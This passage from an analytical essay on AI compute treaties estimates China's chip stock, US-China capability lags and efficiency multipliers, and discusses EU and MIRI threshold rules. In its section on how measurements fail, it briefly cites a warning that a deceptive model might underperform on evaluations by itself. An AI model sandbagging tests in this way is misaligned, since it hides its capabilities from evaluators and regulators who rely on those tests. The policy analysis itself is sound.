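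Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Rented compute is harder still to estimate. American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up plausible ranges for the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for unknown ones. The median estimate is about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than any other single source of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their chips serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

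| Source of compute | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | Not given separately | Yes |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 200,000 | Not given separately | No |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (Epoch AI: 660,000) | 194,000 to 1.3 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |
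| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figures in the table are ChinaTalk's, apart from Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling. The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world. A second ChinaTalk writer independently arrived at about the same total by estimating the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Even so, ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

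A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, since an H100 performs about one quadrillion of those a second. ChinaTalk's categories for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's newer estimates, which use customs records, put about 10% of all AI compute sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% is consistent with the 5% ownership figure because the customs method counts chips by country instead of by owner and includes the chips China makes itself. Still, a treaty that set duties in proportion to compute would give China twice the duties if it used the customs figure instead of the ownership figure.

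### How uncounted compute can look like efficiency

An inspector cannot observe a state's efficiency multiplier directly. The inspector would estimate the state's effective compute from what its models can do, then divide by the compute on record. If the state really has u times as much compute as the record shows, the result is too high by the same factor:

Apparent multiplier = u × true multiplier

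The first two rows of the table, which correspond to Epoch AI's 5%, add up to 1.16 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese developers actually have 2.8 million, u is 2.4. Chinese engineers using the same methods as their American competitors would then appear to get 2.4 times as much out of each chip.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on which chips are counted. The five largest American owners hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, or 14 million H100-equivalents. That is 12 times China's recorded compute, about 8 times the compute inside China when smuggled chips and chips from smaller makers are included, and about 5 times the total when rented chips are added. In a treaty between the two states, China's share of their combined compute would be 8%, 11% or 17%, depending on which of these counts is used. Including all of these chips would raise China's share about as much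 as a doubling of Chinese efficiency would.

Rented chips are also hard to assign to a country, since the cluster in Johor could count as Malaysian by location, American through Oracle or Chinese through ByteDance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from them. A reader objected that the delay is not much of a barrier to training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data matter more. The objection seems right, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside one data centre. But the rented chips are spread over many sites, and no developer could use all of them as a single cluster.

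Some errors in counting compute make Chinese developers look less efficient than they are. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out, and considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips perform as advertised. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, points out that Chinese chips use different software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each. Counting these chips at their rated speed therefore overstates the compute that Chinese developers can use.

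Hidden chips cannot distort a multiplier based on a single model's training compute, because that compute is calculated from the model's size and its number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama would be the same even if DeepSeek owned far more chips than it has disclosed. The extra chips would help explain how DeepSeek had enough compute for the experiments that led to V3.

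### How far behind US evaluators place Chinese models

A state's capability lag is how many months its best model came after the first foreign model of equal capability. The most detailed official measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5 in capability, about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

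CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θ, each question j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, for this report from results covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

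On that scale, V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as V4-Pro, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 46% | 32% |
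| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

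V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It trailed badly on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek included in its own report. Outsiders have limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions, and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, is private. Developers therefore have little chance to train for either. These three tests account for much of the difference between two months and eight.

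Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about six months overall and four for cyber. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, although the gap was smaller on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

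The evidence on Kimi K3 is thinner. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only its cyber abilities, and the unusual way Moonshot hosts K3 limited the tests they could run. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, which the best American models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws.

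The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished in six and seven. The network had no defenders and an intentional route in, so K3's one success is evidence only about small, poorly protected systems. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

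### Why other measures put the gap anywhere from weeks to 14 months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other measures give a much smaller gap.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
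| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro with earlier American models | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | 6 months overall, 4 for cyber |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4-Pro with earlier American models | 2 months |
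| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models' ratings on Arena | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, autumn 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | About 3% |

The percentages are the least informative figures. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The best models are rated around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points. By the usual rating formula, that means people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. The margin between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini was just as narrow.

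The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no prediction would change, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. On CAISI's scale, V4-Pro is 37% behind GPT-5.5. Stanford's index, as China Daily quotes it, describes the gap as "effectively closed", but a percentage of an arbitrary score cannot support that. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures have the same problem. They fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The decline does suggest that Chinese models have gained ground, which matters more than the size of any one percentage.

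The measures also test different kinds of work. People voting on Arena mostly judge short answers, while CAISI's tests include long tasks that require a model to use tools and recover from mistakes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after K3's release that the model had come first on Arena's front-end coding test, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later the two institutes found K3 far behind on cyber attacks. These results can both be true, but the cyber result is more relevant to a treaty concerned with dangerous capabilities.

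Experts disagree about what K3's release shows. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that it had overturned the conventional estimate that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. thezvi's blog post *On Kimi K3* argues, in effect, that K3 is about as good as expected for its size, given that its benchmark scores flatter it. A preliminary, unofficial calculation puts K3's score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

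Even on a single index, a small uncertainty in a model's score can change its lag by months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first American model at that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag was five months. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is 148.4, the lag was eight months, because GPT-5 passed that score in August 2025. If it is 159.3, no American model had matched K2.6 when it was released, and GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly passed it three days later.

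The measured lag also varies over time, shrinking with each strong Chinese release and widening with each strong American one. These comparisons all use public models, so if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between laboratories is longer than the lag between releases.

### How far to trust CAISI's figures

CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. The main technical objection is that three of the nine tests account for nearly all of V4-Pro's deficit. CAISI built two of those three, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench. Keeping a test private is the best protection against developers training their models for it, but it also means outsiders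 have to trust the scores CAISI reports.

Weighting the five fields equally does not give them equal influence either. Every model in the table scores at least 92% in mathematics, so V4-Pro leads Opus 4.6 there by at most five percentage points, which cannot offset its deficits of 14 to 17 points on the harder tests. A harder mathematics test might have widened V4-Pro's lead or reversed it. Using a single ability score also assumes that models differ mainly in overall ability, which fits V4-Pro poorly because it is strong in mathematics and weak in cyber security.

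Small choices in test set-up also affect the scores. CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model and its limits on tokens. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests until CAISI switched to a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. It scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later.

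CAISI's independence is also in doubt. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department to explain press reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments (Khanna 2026). If the reports are right, the published evaluations are only some of those CAISI carried out. Nothing in them suggests that CAISI altered a score, and its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, which rests on different data.

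### Converting a lag in months into a gap in compute

A lag in months can be compared with a ratio of chips if both are expressed in effective compute. Suppose the leading state's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If the follower's best model today matches the leader's best model from L years ago, then the follower has the effective compute that the leader had L years ago, and

Effective-compute gap = g^L

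The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly growth in the leader's algorithmic efficiency. If R is the ratio of the two states' compute, the follower's efficiency multiplier relative to the leader's is

m = R ÷ g^L

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a lag of eight months has L = 2/3. The largest training runs grew by roughly 5× a year until about 2024. If efficiency grows 3× a year, g is 15 and the effective gap is 15^(2/3), or about 6, so the follower gets about 1.6 times as much out of each operation as the leader. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, g is 50 and the effective gap is about 14. The follower is then further behind in effective compute than in chips, and there is no undercount.

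More recent data suggest that training compute is growing more slowly than 5× a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 (August 2025) is 6.6 × 10^25, which is growth of only 1.6× a year. With xAI's Grok 4 as the end point, at a speculative 5 × 10^26 FLOP, growth is 3.9× a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is between those two rates.

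| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | g | Effective gap at 8 months | Follower's multiplier | Follower's share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 7% |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 21% |
| 2.5× | 10× | 25 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 1.6× | 3× | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 26% |
| 1.6× | 10× | 16 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 14% |

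The follower's share of compute is 9% throughout, and the undercount ranges from 17 percentage points to below zero. Slower growth makes the follower look more efficient, because an eight-month lag then corresponds to a smaller gap. But the rows that combine slow growth in compute with slow growth in efficiency are the least plausible. Capabilities kept improving quickly in the year to early 2026 while training compute grew little, so efficiency probably grew faster than 3× a year. If efficiency grew 10× a year, the two lower compute growth rates give the follower an efficiency multiplier of 1.2 to 1.6, which would add one to five percentage points to its share.

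The choice of lag matters even more than the growth rates. The results below assume a g of 25 and a tenfold compute gap.

| Lag | Effective gap | Follower's multiplier | Follower's share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (DeepSeek's own tests) | 1.7 | 5.8 | 37% |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 8 months (CAISI on V4-Pro) | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10% |
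| 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum) | 43 | 0.2 | 2% |

Whoever chooses the benchmarks would therefore determine most of the correction. A state that wanted lighter duties would argue for tests on which its models do badly.

The multiplier depends directly on the compute ratio, so counting the chips that Epoch AI's 5% leaves out changes it. If China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 than 10 to 1. With an eight-month lag and g at 25, the multiplier then falls from 1.2 to about 0.6. Chinese developers would be getting less out of each operation than American ones, and their apparent advantage would come entirely from the uncounted chips. If efficiency instead grows 3× a year and compute 2.5×, a small advantage remains, with a multiplier of about 1.3.

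CAISI's match between V4-Pro and GPT-5 allows a check that doesn't depend on national totals. Pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Over the same eight months, American developers also improved their methods, by a factor of 2.1 if efficiency grows 3× a year and 4.6 if it grows 10×. Dividing the sevenfold saving by these factors leaves DeepSeek with an efficiency advantage of 3.3× at the slower rate and 1.5×, again modest, at the faster one. However, GPT-5's training compute is partly guesswork, and the figure for V4-Pro leaves out everything after pre-training.

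### Why a state's stock of chips differs from one model's training compute

Very little of a state's compute stock goes into its best model, but the conversion is calculated as if all of it did. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached on V3, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China could pre-train V4-Pro in a little over four hours.

A country's largest training run does not necessarily produce its best model. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5. It came out a month earlier and scored 147.4 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Chinese developers would have looked far more efficient to an inspector who compared China's best model with Grok 4 than to one who compared it with GPT-5.

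How a state divides its chips among developers also affects the lag. Suppose both states use identical methods and the larger state's 100 units are split equally among five companies, each with 20. If the smaller state gives all 10 of its units to one company, that company has half the compute of each rival in the larger state. With g at 25, its models trail by about two and a half months. If the smaller state also splits its chips equally among five companies, each has 2 units, a tenth of a rival's compute, and the lag is about eight and a half months.

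In both cases, an observer who knew only the national totals would see a tenfold gap in chips. The observer would infer that the smaller state had a fivefold efficiency advantage from the short lag and no advantage from the long one, although its engineers had the same methods each time. China is closer to the second case, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all train large models of their own. If Beijing merged their efforts, the lag could shorten by months without new chips or better algorithms.

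## Adjusting a state's compute for efficiency

A treaty that divides duties by compute could adjust each state's total for how efficiently its developers use their chips. This efficiency-adjusted compute is the state's total multiplied by an efficiency multiplier. Regulators could also lower thresholds for everyone at a common rate, or leave the compute figures unchanged and test the models. The earlier example of two states with 100 and 10 units of compute shows how each method affects the smaller state's 9% share.

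### Lowering the threshold every year

The simplest correction adjusts for better algorithms the way prices are adjusted for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in "2023-level effective compute". Regulators set a threshold for the base year and divide it each year by r, the estimated yearly factor of algorithmic progress.

If the base is the end of 2023 and r is 3, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, just low enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, which took 3.5 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP and came out in January 2025. If r is 2, the threshold falls only to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too high to cover R1. Published estimates of r run from about 1.1 to 300, so the choice of rate largely determines which models the rule covers.

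The index leaves the smaller state's share at 9%, because it treats every state's compute alike.

A fixed rate is also slow to reflect sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If another advance of that size occurred, an index that adjusts by 3× a year would take nearly two years to account for it.

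A lower threshold covers many more developers. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 above 10^23. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that algorithmic progress can justify either lowering or raising a threshold. Lowering it keeps it tied to the same capability, while raising it spares universities and start-ups that can now afford models once limited to the largest companies. They add that the threshold need not fall faster than algorithms improve. If society gets better at handling a given capability, regulators can lower the threshold more slowly or even raise it.

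Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold set relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This needs no estimate of r, but it works badly for a treaty meant to address efficient states. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, above the estimates for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and all the Chinese language models on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

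### Reading a multiplier off a reference curve

Inspectors can give each state its own multiplier by asking how much compute a reference developer would have needed to match the state's best models. They need a capability test, the score and training compute of each of those models, and a curve fitted to the reference developer's models. Then

Efficiency multiplier = compute the curve gives for the model's score ÷ compute the model took

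Suppose the reference developer's models score 50 after 10^25 FLOP and gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The larger state's best model took 10^26 FLOP and scores 60, the same as the reference developer's would, so the state's multiplier is 1. The smaller state's best model took 10^25 FLOP and scores 52. The reference developer would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that score, so the multiplier is 1.6. The two states have 100 and 16 units of efficiency-adjusted compute, and the smaller state's share of the total rises from 9% to 14%.

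If the smaller state's model had scored three points higher, its multiplier would have doubled and its share would have been 24%. If the model had scored three points lower, the multiplier would have halved and the share would have been 7%.

Real models scatter at least that widely. The curve that Epoch AI used to estimate GPT-4o's training compute was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its result for DeepSeek-V2 would give DeepSeek a multiplier of 4.6. Some of that may be real efficiency, but a model can also land above the curve because it was trained for the test or because the chosen tests suit it. A single score isn't enough to tell these causes apart. If a multiplier of 1.6 is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the smaller state's share could be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

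In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute as a regulatory measure for the time being. They thought a standard basket of benchmarks might one day turn it into the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. CAISI and Epoch AI have since built something like that basket, but the calculation also requires training compute, which most leading companies still keep secret.

### Inferring the multiplier from the capability lag

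A treaty can adjust for efficiency using the capability lag between two states instead of individual models' training compute. The smaller state's multiplier, m, is R ÷ g^L, where R is the ratio of the two states' compute, g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute and L is the lag in years. If training compute grows 5× a year, CAISI's eight-month lag gives a multiplier of 1.6 if efficiency grows 3× a year and 0.7 if it grows 10×. The smaller state's adjusted share of compute is then 14% or 7%, respectively.

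The uncertainty is as large as the correction. The multiplier adds at most five percentage points, but the two growth rates, both defensible, give results seven points apart, one above the uncorrected figure and one below it. If the states split a $100 million inspection budget, the smaller one would owe $9 million without a correction, and $14 million or $7 million with one.

There is an odder problem in the algebra. The smaller state's share is m ÷ (m + R), and putting R ÷ g^L in place of m gives

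Smaller state's share = 1 ÷ (1 + g^L)

Once the lag sets the multiplier, R drops out, so the number of chips has no effect on the result. The smaller state could double its compute stock, and its share would stay at 14% until it released a better model. One advantage is that smuggled and rented chips can no longer distort the share. But the treaty would then be measuring capability and expressing it in units of compute, which would raise the same disputes over benchmarks as any other measure of capability.

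### Testing the models that compute picks out

Regulators can also use compute only to decide which models to examine, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer reports any training run above a compute threshold, evaluators test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards the developer has to adopt depend on the results. Precautions that the threshold triggered can lapse if the tests show the model does not need them.

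This method produces a decision about each model, so it does not itself give each state a share. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and in one year the larger state trains ten models above it and the smaller state trains one. If evaluators find dangerous capabilities in four of the ten and also in the one, the smaller state has a fifth of the models that need safeguards, although it has only 9% of the compute. If its engineers had been efficient enough to train the same model on 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would have fallen below the threshold and evaluators would not have tested it.

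The threshold therefore has to sit below the level at which a typical developer reaches the dangerous capability. If the most efficient developer has a multiplier of 5, the threshold for a capability that ordinarily takes 10^25 FLOP should be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of 10 because better methods after pre-training can make an existing model much more capable. A rough estimate of the multiplier is enough here, since too wide a margin leads to some unnecessary tests, while the same mistake in a formula for shares gives a state the wrong share.

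Evaluations also have weaknesses. Heim and Koessler note that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, and that small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that nobody can yet translate benchmark results into levels of risk with much confidence.

Capability tests also come too late for a treaty that aims to stop anyone building a dangerous model, because evaluators need a model to test. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that a developer makes many copies of a model's parameters during training, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a state that deleted a dangerous model would therefore have no way to prove the deletion to a rival. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities than compute, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities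 before training it.

### How the measurements fail

The reference curve works worst when developers keep their training compute secret. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advised the European Commission on its threshold. They observed that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training, and they relied partly on informal conversations with AI company employees. Analysts can't fill the gap by estimating a model's compute from its score on the curve, because the multiplier would then divide that estimate by itself and equal 1 for every secretive developer.

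Asking developers to report this figure invites false reports, because a state can lower its multiplier by overstating the compute its best model took. If the smaller state doubles the reported figure, its multiplier falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and its share from 14% to 7%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States under its revoked executive order, and Britain all relied on self-reported compute with no independent check. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but a chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and it would take about four more years before enough chips had them.

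Benchmarks stop being useful for estimating efficiency as scores approach the maximum, because the reference curve flattens. Suppose tenfold more compute takes the reference developer from 94% to 96% on a mathematics test. A model that gains two points by luck would look ten times as efficient as it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the best American models all scored above 95% on several of CAISI's mathematics tests, so those scores are consistent with almost any efficiency multiplier.

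Companies usually tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make an efficient state look more efficient. A treaty would give them a reason to make their models score lower. Heim and Koessler warn that a company can design a model to do badly on the chosen tests while keeping the ability the tests are meant to detect, and that a deceptive model might underperform on its own. On the reference curve above, understating a score by three points is enough to halve a multiplier.

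The lag is even easier to manipulate, since a state only has to release its models later. With g at 25 and a lag of eight months, the smaller state's share is 10%. If its developers hold back their best model for two more months, the share falls to 6%. If the larger state's companies delay by two months instead, the lag shrinks to six months and the smaller state's share rises to 17%, with no change in either state's chips or methods.

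Both kinds of multiplier also take an efficiency measured on one training run and apply it to a state's entire stock of chips. A method's efficiency gain can grow or shrink at larger scale, so a multiplier of 1.6 at 10^25 FLOP might be 1.2 or 2.5 at 10^26, which would put the smaller state's share at 11% or 20%. Inspectors could measure the multiplier at that scale only by watching the state train a larger model, which the treaty may well forbid.

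The adjustment also has to attribute distilled capability to someone, and the EU has a rule for this. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), anyone who distils a model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train must add that model's compute to the distilled model's total. The total for DeepSeek's largest Qwen student would therefore include R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP as well as the about 8 × 10^20 FLOP used to distil it.

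Counting the same operations for two models does no harm when applying a threshold, but it does not work for shares. If distilling the larger state's models turns the smaller state's 10 units into 30, a rule like the EU's produces a total of 130 units when only 110 exist. Leaving out the borrowed 20 restores the total and the smaller state's 9% share, but the figure then ignores some of what that state can do. The negotiators would have to decide whether to charge states for what they can do or for what they contributed.

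### How a multiplier changes what states want

An efficiency multiplier penalizes a state for being efficient. If the smaller state's engineers made their methods three times as efficient, its share would rise to 23%, and it would pay more for inspections without having bought any more compute. Much of this work is useful in its own right because it makes AI cheaper to run and reduces its electricity use.

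Adjusting compute for efficiency also discourages developers from publishing. Outsiders could calculate how much compute V3 took only because DeepSeek had reported the model's size, its token count and its chip time. Under a treaty with multipliers, those numbers would be evidence for a higher adjusted compute total, and a company that published nothing would probably get the default multiplier of 1. Heim and Koessler also object that publishing effective compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals and intensify competition.

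The smaller state can have the opposite incentive with its methods, because its share falls again if the larger state adopts its improvement. A government that cared only about its bill would therefore hide its numbers and give away its techniques. That is close to the worst combination for a treaty meant to limit dangerous capabilities, because the techniques would help every other state too.

Using raw compute also distorts incentives. A state that pays by the chip can cut its bill by replacing chips with better algorithms, which then make the treaty's thresholds less effective. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of efficiency multiplier, but a weak one for applying it to a compute-poor state, which already has every reason to economise on chips it cannot buy.

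### What the EU does about its threshold

EU law requires updates to its compute threshold but contains no formula for them. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 3 says the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper operations let more developers reach the threshold but do not make a model trained at 10^25 FLOP any more capable.

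The Commission has received advice to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. They think a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of following a fixed capability, which algorithmic progress makes increasingly difficult. An index would lower the threshold instead. A treaty has to choose between the two approaches, because monitoring the most advanced models calls for a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, while keeping a known capability from spreading calls for one that falls.

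Under the law, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, however little compute it took, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. In practice, the EU already uses compute as a first filter and can override it with evidence about the model.

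Using that evidence takes staff. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the threshold fell by a factor of three every year, the unit would soon have more models than it could test.

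The United States briefly had a similar arrangement under Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which told the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds regularly. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have let a new state agency update a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that regulators of new technologies have often updated definitions too slowly, which left them useless or counterproductive. It suggests that Congress let agencies change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards.

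### MIRI's draft and the end of compute limits

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the Director-General, who heads its technical body, could change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, approved it. Each country would have a veto, so a lower threshold that hurt one more than the other might last only a month.

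The draft also closes some loopholes in measuring compute. It counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so training in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did with V3, doesn't lower a developer's compute count. Models from before the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, a tenth of the limit for new models. Anyone who trains above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all the code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would then have most of what they need to calculate a multiplier.

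The draft agreement does not adjust a state's compute for efficiency. Instead, it would restrict research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for advanced AI, to keep the efficiency multipliers from growing. A division of the technical body would classify such research as either controlled, which it would monitor, or prohibited, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Several of the methods in V3 would probably be controlled or prohibited. The draft doesn't tie costs to compute either. The members of the Executive Council would pay for the agreement on a scale that they set by consensus.

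Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but necessary. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, they argue, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks threefold each year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At full speed, 16 H100s would need 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic progress continued for three years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine months at 3× a year, or in a week at 10×.

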